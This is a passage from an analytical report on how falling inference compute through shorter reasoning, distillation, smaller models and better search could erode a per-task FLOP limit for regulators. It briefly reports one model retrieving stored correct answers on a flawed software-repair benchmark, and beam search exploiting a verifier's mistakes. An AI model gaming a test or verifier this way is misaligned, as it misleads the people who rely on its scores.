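The same article compares token use over time on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 solved the same share at its low setting with about 5 million, a reduction by a factor of 8.6 in eight months.

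The cost fell only about threefold, because the price per token more than tripled. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, so the tokens cost about $189 in April and $70 in December. The change in the number of operations is harder to determine, since OpenAI publishes neither model's active parameters. Operations fell 8.6-fold if the two models used equal compute per token, or about threefold if compute per token rose in line with price. Profit margins and chip costs also affect prices, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

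A widely repeated claim about Claude Opus 4.5's token savings also needs adjusting for price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model, at medium effort, matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer. The 76% cut reduced output tokens by a factor of about 4.2, but Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million output tokens and Sonnet 4.5 cost $15, so output cost fell by a factor of only about 2.5. Anthropic also ran this benchmark with no thinking budget, so the saving may have come mostly from shorter work with code and tools, and it is weak evidence about reasoning chains.

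Later comparisons give scores on both sides:

| Comparison | Tokens | Earlier or rival score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, before and after changes to the surrounding software | About 6 times fewer | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, Coding Agent Index | One third | 55 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | About one third | 53 | 53 |
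| GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-5.5, ExploitBench | Comparable | 47.9% | 73.5% |

The largest saving came from changing the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems over many turns. In a guide for developers, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on this test, with about a sixth of the output tokens, once the software kept the model's earlier reasoning available and compressed older text. Because the weights were the same, the saving in operations here should be closer to the saving in tokens, though the token figure leaves out the compute used to read input. The compute required for a task can therefore drop without a model release that a regulator might notice.

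Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost about 15% more, at 2.5 times the price per token. A third of the tokens at 2.5 times the price would cost 17% less, so the tokens Astra saved were probably among the cheaper kinds, such as stored text that the model rereads. Astra did better work, and the comparison does not show what it would have cost to match Sol's score of 55.

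The ExploitBench result, from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), is an example of what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. A limit on output tokens would have treated both models alike, although the newer one was much better at the work that worries regulators.

Token use has not fallen with every release. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 performed better than Opus 4.7 on coding while using about as many tokens. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes one customer who saw similar performance on legal work with 26% fewer tokens, and another who needed about a seventh of the reasoning tokens on a trading benchmark. Anthropic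 chose these testimonials, and they include no scores, so they can't establish a general rate.

### What extra effort buys

Most providers let users choose a reasoning effort, which may range from "none" or "low" to "max". In a paper published in October 2026, Sun and colleagues compared these settings for eight models on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks and prompts fixed. Higher effort usually raised the average score. Between low and extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 75.7% to 96.7% on AIME and from 49.4% to 70.8% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

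But the higher setting often failed on tasks that the lower one had solved. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

Luck could explain much of this, because each model tried each command-line task only once per setting. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues also analysed a coding benchmark, DeepSWE, with four runs per task. Reversals still occurred, but at rates they describe as comparable to chance. The study gives little reason to think that extra reasoning damages a model's ability on particular tasks, but it does show that a user who pays for more reasoning may still see the model fail a task it would have solved with less.

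On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.5 times as much at extra-high effort as at low on Terminal-Bench, and 4.5 times as much on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. These figures are in dollars, but more tokens from the same model also mean more operations. If a regulator measured compute at high effort and set the limit at half that amount, the same model could complete many of the tasks under the limit on the first day by running at a lower setting. C₀, the compute required at the start, therefore has to be measured at the lowest effort that completes the task.

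The software repairs also show how a flawed test can exaggerate the value of reasoning. The original benchmark left the correct repair in the project's stored history, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. The apparent benefit of heavy reasoning disappeared for this model, though the margin of error is wide with only 44 tasks.

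Elsewhere, the effect of reasoning effort depends on the model and the task. On physical reasoning questions, *CaveBench* (2026) found that more effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Google Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on a video game that keeps running while they think, and no model completed more tasks at high effort than at low.

### Tasks that need long reasoning

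Shortening a model's reasoning reduces accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, a test of moderately difficult mathematics, the long-reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored 96.2% and the short-reasoning version scored 94.6%. On the harder AIME, the scores were 77.5% and 60.8%.

The same pattern holds for newer models on long programming tasks. Using the DeepSWE runs, Sun and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Luna, given two attempts at each task, would solve 2.8% of tasks at low effort and 70.6% at extra-high effort. For the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates were 59.6% and 79.9%. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long data-analysis tasks, each increase in effort raised the scores of every GPT-6 and Claude model, and the step from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points.

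Much of the work in such tasks lies outside the reasoning chain. An agent has to open files, run programs and read the results. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often have more of these steps, and that further reinforcement learning does not seem to compress them into single passes through the model. In the DeepSWE runs, input tokens made up 69 to 91% of the cost and reasoning at most 15%. Even a fivefold cut in reasoning would therefore save at most 12% of the cost, unless the agent also took fewer steps.

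Taking fewer steps may lower the quality of the work. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 45. Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 45 points below Sol on that benchmark, although Astra did better on most of the others. The company did not test whether taking fewer turns caused the lower rating.

### A fivefold cut in the worked example

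The system in the earlier example uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for 20 attempts of 50,000 tokens each. If developers shorten each attempt to 10,000 tokens and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4 × 10¹⁶, well under the limit of 10¹⁷. Halving the length would bring the total down to the limit.

Each shorter attempt could be considerably less reliable, and the system could still match its original overall chance of success within the limit. Each would use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the limit would allow 50 of them. The original system had a 14% chance of success per attempt and a 95% chance over 20 attempts. With 50 attempts, a success rate of about 6% per attempt gives the same overall chance, provided that a program can recognise a correct answer. If the rate fell below about 3%, the system would need more than 100 attempts, and the shorter chains would save no compute.

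A fivefold cut in tokens within about a year has good support for self-contained mathematics, where the FrontierMath comparison shows a larger one. A fivefold cut in operations has less support, because the models that wrote fewer tokens usually charged more for each, and they may have used more compute for each as well. Taking price as a rough guide to compute per token gives these totals:

| Basis | Saving | Compute per task |
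|---|---|---|
| Fivefold cut, same compute per token | 5 times | 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| FrontierMath, adjusted for price | About 3 times | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Opus 4.5 against Sonnet 4.5, adjusted for price | About 2.5 times | 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Long agent task with 15% of its compute in reasoning, fivefold cut in reasoning only | 1.14 times | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

A threefold saving is the safer assumption for mathematics and short programming tasks, and it would be enough to bring the example under the limit. The long agent task would still exceed the limit unless the model also needed fewer steps, fewer attempts or less compute per token.

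## Smaller models that inherit reasoning

Shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens a task takes, while a smaller model reduces the compute per token. If the system in the worked example had 25 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, and nothing else changed, the task would take 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, half the limit. But a smaller model trained in the same way usually solves fewer problems or needs more text to solve them. Developers can avoid much of this loss through *distillation*, which trains the small model (the *student*) on the outputs of a larger one (the *teacher*).

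### Copying the teacher's solutions

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes full solutions, including the reasoning, to a large set of problems with known answers. A program then checks each final answer against the correct one, or runs tests if the solution is code, and discards the solutions that fail. The developers train the student to predict the remaining solutions token by token, just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text, so it learns the reasoning steps as well as the answers.

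A correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team also removed solutions that repeated themselves, guessed, or ended in a summary that contradicted the reasoning. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept several correct solutions to each problem so that the student model would learn more than one approach.

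DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested how much the teacher contributes. The company used R1 to write 800,000 training examples and trained open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it took a 32-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The distilled model of the same size did better on every test:

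| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning probably helps small models less because it needs successful attempts to reinforce, and small models produce few of them on hard problems. DeepSeek had earlier tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME.

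The 26-point gap on AIME also depends on how good DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was at the time. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen team, scored 79.5% on AIME in tests published a few months later.

DeepSeek's student models save less computation than their sizes suggest. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student uses all of its parameters, so it needs just 14% fewer operations per token than R1. The 14-billion-parameter student needs 62% fewer, but it scored 69.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1.

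A per-task limit would do little to prevent distillation itself. If R1's examples averaged 10,000 tokens, each took about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate, less than a hundredth of the limit in the worked example. All 800,000 would have taken about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as 3,000 runs of the example task, not counting the solutions DeepSeek discarded.

### Scoring the student's own work

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student therefore writes the solutions. The teacher reads them and, at each token, computes its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A common measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

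**D = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))**

where q(x) is the student's probability for a possible next token x, p(x) is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the student gives "7" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. Then D is about 0.31, and it would be zero if the two models agreed.

Reinforcement learning usually produces one score for a whole attempt, whereas the teacher here provides a correction at every token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the information from each attempt stays roughly constant in reinforcement learning but grows with the attempt's length in distillation. A wrong solution of 10,000 tokens can therefore teach the student something at each step.

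The Qwen team compared the two methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from a teacher's solutions:

| Further training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, at least one success in 64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the chip time. Unlike reinforcement learning, it also raised the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts. That increase matters for a system like the one in the worked example, which makes many attempts and keeps a correct one.

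The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, so distillation takes little compute only for a developer who can already use a stronger model. DeepSeek concluded that advancing the frontier may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore mainly lowers the compute required for capabilities that some larger model already has.

The method can also fail during training. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student learning a set of logic puzzles improved, then collapsed midway through training and never caught up with its teacher. The paper's modified method avoided the collapse, and a 0.6-billion-parameter student outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher on those puzzles. On AIME 2024, the modified method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 10% to above 41% in 150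 training updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25%.

Of the Qwen team's own student models, Qwen3-30B-A3B is the most relevant to a FLOP limit, because only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token. It scored 80.4% on AIME 2024 and 65.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 79.5% and 65.6% for QwQ-32B, which uses all 32 billion of its parameters. If the two models wrote reasoning chains of similar length, Qwen3-30B-A3B used less than a tenth as many operations per task, but Yang and colleagues don't report the lengths. A provider still has to keep all 30 billion parameters in memory, which affects the price but not the number of operations.

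### The best small models of 2026

VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, has only 3 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues distilled solutions from stronger models into it, used reinforcement learning, and then trained it on the best solutions from its own earlier versions. They finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which taught it to follow instructions more reliably. They compare it with much larger models, including DeepSeek V3.2:

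| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2% | 82.4% |

V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so VibeThinker needs about one-twelfth as many operations per token. The reduction per task could be smaller, since Xu and colleagues don't say how many tokens each model needed. Part of VibeThinker's training used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, although a later stage rewarded brevity.

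Xu and colleagues raised the AIME score to 97.1% by having the model write 32 solutions to each problem, check five important claims in each, and give more weight to answers whose claims passed. Thirty-two attempts by a model with 3 billion parameters use 2.6 times as much compute as one attempt of the same length by V3.2, not counting the checks.

Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker on programming contests held in April and May 2026, to see whether it had merely learned old test questions. It solved the problem on 123 of 128 first submissions, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that VibeThinker can handle new problems of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence about other work. Xu and colleagues say that it doesn't match leading systems in general ability.

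Larger "small" models have broader abilities. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B score highest. The software developer Willison (2026) was impressed by Qwen3.8 27B, and the investor Tunguz, in *birds dont fly like planes neither does ai*, reports that it scored one point higher on the Intelligence Index than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. However, GLM-5.2 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the 28-fold difference in size overstates the difference in operations per token. Tunguz also suggests that small models have memorised less and must reason more to compensate, which would further reduce the compute saved.

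Some small models now also need few reasoning tokens. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, running without a reasoning chain, matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier. For tasks like those in its index, the required compute had fallen because models were smaller and used fewer reasoning tokens.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's Intelligence Index score rose from 10, for Llama 3 70B, to 47, for a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Llama uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token, while Flash uses 13 billion, so operations per token fell more than fivefold. But total operations per task may well have risen, because Flash can generate a long reasoning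 chain and Llama 3 was not a reasoning model.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast capability per parameter is growing. They define a model's *capability density* as

**ρ = N̂ / N**

where N is the number of parameters it has and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with 3 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 9 billion has a density of 3.

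To build the reference, they trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters and training tokens. A second formula, fitted with the help of larger open models, converts that error into a benchmark score. Inverting both formulas converts a score into N̂, assuming the reference model trains on one trillion tokens.

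Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model about four months after Mistral released it. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, this version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, and the highest density doubled every 3.5 months, or grew nearly elevenfold per year. At that rate, the fourfold cut in the worked example would take seven months.

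A per-task limit would probably erode more slowly than this rate implies. The reference model trains on one trillion tokens, but the Qwen team trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so part of a newer model's higher density may come from much longer training. Longer training does reduce inference compute, but it uses more training compute, and developers can't extend it indefinitely. The reference curve also comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters, so applying it to models dozens of times larger is a long extrapolation. And Xiao and colleagues tested base models, which have not yet had the training that produces long reasoning chains, so density is weak evidence of how many tokens a hard task needs.

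The Qwen team's comparison of its own base models suggests a slower rate. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model beat the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model on 10 of 15 benchmarks, about seven months after the older model's release. Size therefore fell by a factor of 2.25, while the law predicts a factor of 4. This doesn't contradict the law, which describes only the densest model available at any time, but it shows that a strong developer's ordinary progress can be slower.

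The trend also appears not to extend to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on factual recall. Ten times as many parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Among models of the same size, newer ones did no better than older ones, although the densing law predicts a gain of about 15 points per year. The paper calls this a falsification of the law. It seems safer to conclude only that the law fails for factual recall, since the study that proposed it measured mostly reasoning and programming, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that density has risen on reasoning tests.

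Xiao and colleagues also found that distillation and pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model, usually produced models with lower density than the originals. This is compatible with the results for reasoning models. A student with a quarter of its teacher's parameters and an eighth of its teacher's effective size has half the density, but it can still do the easier tasks its teacher can do, using a quarter of the operations per token.

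### What a smaller model costs in tokens

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 study helps estimate how many extra tokens a model needs if its developer simply trains it with less compute. He combined benchmark scores and token totals from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's training compute figures, many of which are estimates. His benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), and a test of reasoning over long documents.

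For each benchmark, he grouped the results by training compute, in bands of half an order of magnitude, and by tokens, in eight bands. He then averaged the ten best scores in each combination and drew one curve for each band of training compute. The curves show how many tokens models in each compute band need to reach a given score.

His exchange rate is based on how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, but he states 1.4 orders, which would be a ratio of about 25.

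The token counts appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions. If so, one pass would average about 8,100 tokens per question for the models with less training and 560 for the others. Since 560 tokens leave little room for a reasoning chain, the comparison may partly be between models that reason at length and models that answer almost directly.

To convert tokens into compute, one also needs the sizes of the models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model, a developer gets the best result from a fixed training budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter, although *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that later work suggests 25. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, uses the same relation, in which parameters and training tokens double together.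 For a model with N parameters,

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²**

Ten times less training compute therefore means √10, or about 3.2, times fewer parameters. The smaller model uses 3.2 times fewer operations per token but writes 14 times as many tokens, so it needs about 4.5 times more compute per task. The result changes with the exchange rate:

| Exchange rate for ten times less training compute | Compute per task for the smaller model |
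|---|---|
| 14 times more tokens (the printed counts) | About 4.5 times more |
| 25 times more tokens (the stated 1.4 orders) | About 8 times more |
| 10 times more inference compute | 10 times more |

The last row follows *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which restates a proposal by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling inference compute can make up for halving training compute. The proposal measures compute in operations, so it already includes the effect of the model's smaller size.

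By all three estimates, a smaller model reduces the compute required only if its developer trains it better than average, through distillation, better data or longer training.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models is cleaner, because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. Which model gained more points per additional token depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the smaller one saves compute on a task only if it needs less than 1.4 times as many tokens.

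*Scale or Reason?* (2025) shows that distilling long reasoning into a small model can also waste compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on reasoning chains was about as accurate as one with 7 billion trained on plain answers. Reasoning models wrote 10 to 15 times as much on such questions, so the smaller model would have used roughly four to six times as much compute. On open-ended questions, reasoning was a better use of compute, and the small reasoning models came close to the best accuracy available for their inference compute.

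The main weakness of Ruiloba Portilla's study, as he says, is a shortage of data. The models in each group also differ in age and training methods, so the exchange rate may reflect more than training compute. He counted tokens without adjusting for model size and did not study repeated attempts at the same problem. The ratio of 14 is best read as a rough figure for one science test at one score.

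### How small a model can get

Developers can keep a small model strong by training it on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' sizes with the sizes that would have been optimal for their training compute, counting only active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. The ratio of actual to optimal size fell by 42% per year, halving about every 15 months.

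Models may shrink by less than this, or even grow, if training budgets rise. If budgets grew fourfold in a year, the optimal size would double, and a typical model would still grow by 16%. With a fixed training budget, the trend would take about two and a half years to produce the fourfold cut in the worked example.

Longer training can make up for a model's smaller size only up to a point. In the formula that Xiao and colleagues use, one part of the error shrinks with more parameters and another with more training tokens, so more text reduces only the second part. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by de Vries that the critical size, below which longer training can't compensate, is about 30% of the optimal size. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model is probably well below that. If it trained on all 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The optimal size for that much compute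 is about 240 billion parameters, so the model is about 13% of the optimal size. De Vries's figure therefore can't be a hard minimum, though it may mark the point where further shrinking takes much more compute.

Another paper he cites, by Huang and colleagues, suggests that the minimum size depends on the task. Below a certain size, a model fails to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up its limited capacity. A benchmark of common problems would not reveal this failure.

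Xu and colleagues suggest a related reason for VibeThinker's uneven results, which is that reasoning consists of procedures a small model can reuse on many problems, while knowledge requires room for many separate facts. The recall tests support the claim about knowledge. VibeThinker's science score is weaker evidence for it, because Qwen3.5-4B, a model of nearly the same size, scored 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, six points higher. Some of VibeThinker's weakness on that test must therefore come from its specialised training. A small model can also look facts up, but every page it reads adds tokens to the task.

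Distilled models can be brittle even on reasoning. The Qwen team's tests include the problems from AIME 2024, those from the following year's contest, and the 2024 problems translated into 55 languages:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, 55 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student of R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 49.6% | 44.6% |
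| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 80.4% | 70.9% | 73.9% |

R1's student was only 7 points behind its teacher on the 2024 contest, but 20 points behind on the 2025 one and 29 behind on the translated problems. A regulator who saw only the 2024 result would have concluded too early that a smaller model could do R1's work. Qwen3-30B-A3B held up about as well as R1 on all three, so small models aren't always brittle. The Qwen team trained it on text in 119 languages and used on-policy distillation as well as copied solutions, and either could explain the difference.

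### A fourfold cut in the worked example

With 25 billion active parameters, the system in the worked example can write up to 100,000 tokens per attempt, twice the original length, before 20 attempts exceed the limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP. The compute it needs depends on how well its developer trained it:

| Model with 25 billion active parameters | Tokens per attempt | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original at the same length | 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
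| Needs twice the length | 100,000 | 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Same methods as the original, less training | About 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The last row extends Ruiloba Portilla's printed counts to a model with a quarter of the parameters and, by the Chinchilla rule, a sixteenth of the training compute. The smaller model would need about 25 times as many tokens, and its score would probably stop improving long before it had generated that many.

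The first row is realistic for mathematics and contest programming, because Qwen3-30B-A3B and VibeThinker-3B matched models with more than ten times their active parameters. The second row is a reasonable guess for reasoning tasks where the student has to work through what a larger model would recall. On tasks that depend on many memorised facts or on rare skills, even a well-trained student may not reach the original success rate, however long it reasons.

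## Better search and checking

The compute a task takes also depends on how many attempts the system makes. Developers can reduce that compute by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by using less of it on attempts that fail.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

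**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Setting this to 90% and solving for k gives the number of attempts needed:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 25% | 9 |
| 50% | 4 |

Raising p from 5% to 25% therefore cuts compute fivefold if the attempts stay the same length.

If a program can check each attempt as it finishes, the system can also stop at the first success. The system in the worked example solves 95% of its tasks by making 20 attempts at each, with a 14% chance of success per attempt. With a check after every attempt, it would still solve 95% but would average only 6.8 attempts per task, or 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP allows 10 attempts, enough to solve 78% of the tasks. Most of the work would therefore fit under the limit on the first day, although a regulator who measured the compute for all 20 attempts would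 put the requirement at twice the limit.

### Choosing among finished attempts

A correct attempt is useful only if the system submits it. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the success rate into the chance that the attempts include a correct one and the chance that the system then picks it. In one experiment, each model wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of them, but when it had to read its three programs and choose one, it submitted a correct one for only 55.

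GLM-5 returned no valid choice in 27 of the 33 lost cases, so poor judgement explains little of the loss. Submitting the first available program in such cases raised the total to 78. Running the programs on the example tests in the problem statement, with no model as judge, raised it to 87. Across five models, this check found a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases that had one, and it cost 12 to 49% less than using the model as judge.

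Many tasks come without tests. One alternative is *best-of-n*, in which a second model scores n finished attempts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Another is a majority vote, which needs no verifier and returns the answer that the most attempts reached. In Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, the accuracy of a vote among M attempts is approximately

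**Φ(√M × μ / σ)**

where μ is the average amount by which one attempt increases the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer, σ is the standard deviation of that amount, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose 30% of attempts reach the correct answer, 20% share one wrong answer, and the rest scatter across other answers. Then the lead μ is 0.1 and σ is 0.7, and a vote among 100 attempts is right about 92% of the time. With a perfect verifier, seven attempts would do about as well. If better training raised the correct share to 40% and lowered the common wrong one to 15%, the vote would need only 16 attempts for the same accuracy. The number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so a moderately better model can save a lot of compute when the system has to rely on voting.

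If the wrong answer is more common, μ is negative, and extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Ren and colleagues found that as the number of attempts grew, the vote's accuracy on individual problems moved towards either 100% or zero.

### Scoring unfinished work

Best-of-n completes every attempt, including those that go wrong in the first line. Some verifiers can score each step as it is written, which allows a *beam search*. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the model writes 16 possible first steps, the verifier keeps the best four, and the model writes four possible next steps for each. This repeats until the solutions are complete. In *lookahead search*, the model also writes a few steps beyond each candidate before the verifier scores it.

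Tree search, which can return to an earlier branch, comes from game-playing programs. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions per second. DeepMind's AlphaGo examined orders of magnitude fewer in Go, a more complex game, because one neural network selected promising moves and another evaluated the resulting positions.

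Evolutionary search does something similar with whole programs. A model rewrites the best programs found so far, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the best of those go into the next round. The search can reach programs that independent attempts would almost never produce, but only if the test rewards partial progress. It needs less compute when the model proposes better changes or a quick preliminary test rejects bad ones.

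Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early measurement of how much compute better search saves, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH set of competition problems and chose the search method according to each problem's difficulty. With 16 attempts' worth of compute, this nearly matched picking the highest-scoring of 64 independent attempts (best-of-n). When the model revised its earlier answers, 64 attempts did better than 256 independent ones.

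However, the comparison leaves out the 2,048 attempts used to estimate each problem's difficulty. That is eight times the largest budget compared, so under a per-task limit the fourfold saving would exist only if the system could judge difficulty with much less compute.

Beam search's advantage also shrank as budgets grew, because it increasingly found solutions, such as ones padded with repetitive steps, that exploited the verifier's mistakes. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods for the same compute. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) later compared search methods on eight open models and found that none was always best. A regulator who tested only one method could therefore overestimate the compute a task requires.

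### Stopping attempts early

Voting systems can save compute by stopping once the result is clear. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common rule that uses only the votes for the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂. Assuming every split between them is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited further attempts is the share of a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution above one half. With a 95% threshold, the system can stop at four votes to none or six to one. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes variants that sample in small batches or give easy questions a single attempt.

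Stopping while attempts are still running is riskier. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method that collects provisional answers from unfinished attempts and stops when the majority answer has been stable for a while. On problems from HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, the method cut one model's accuracy from 70% to 35%. On one problem, 89% of the attempts initially favoured a wrong answer.

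Their own method, MARS, stops only when the remaining attempts are unlikely to change the result. Suppose the leading answer has 300 votes and the runner-up has 150. Each attempt that switches from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so 75 switches would produce a tie. With 20 attempts still running, the lead is safe, but with 400 it may not be. MARS estimates each attempt's chance of switching and makes a cautious assumption about which answer it would switch to.

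*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepConf, a method that measures how strongly the model favours its leading candidates for each next token and averages this over 2,048 tokens. Sixteen complete attempts set a threshold for each problem, and DeepConf abandons any later attempt whose average falls below it. It stops making new attempts once one answer has 95% of the confidence-weighted vote.

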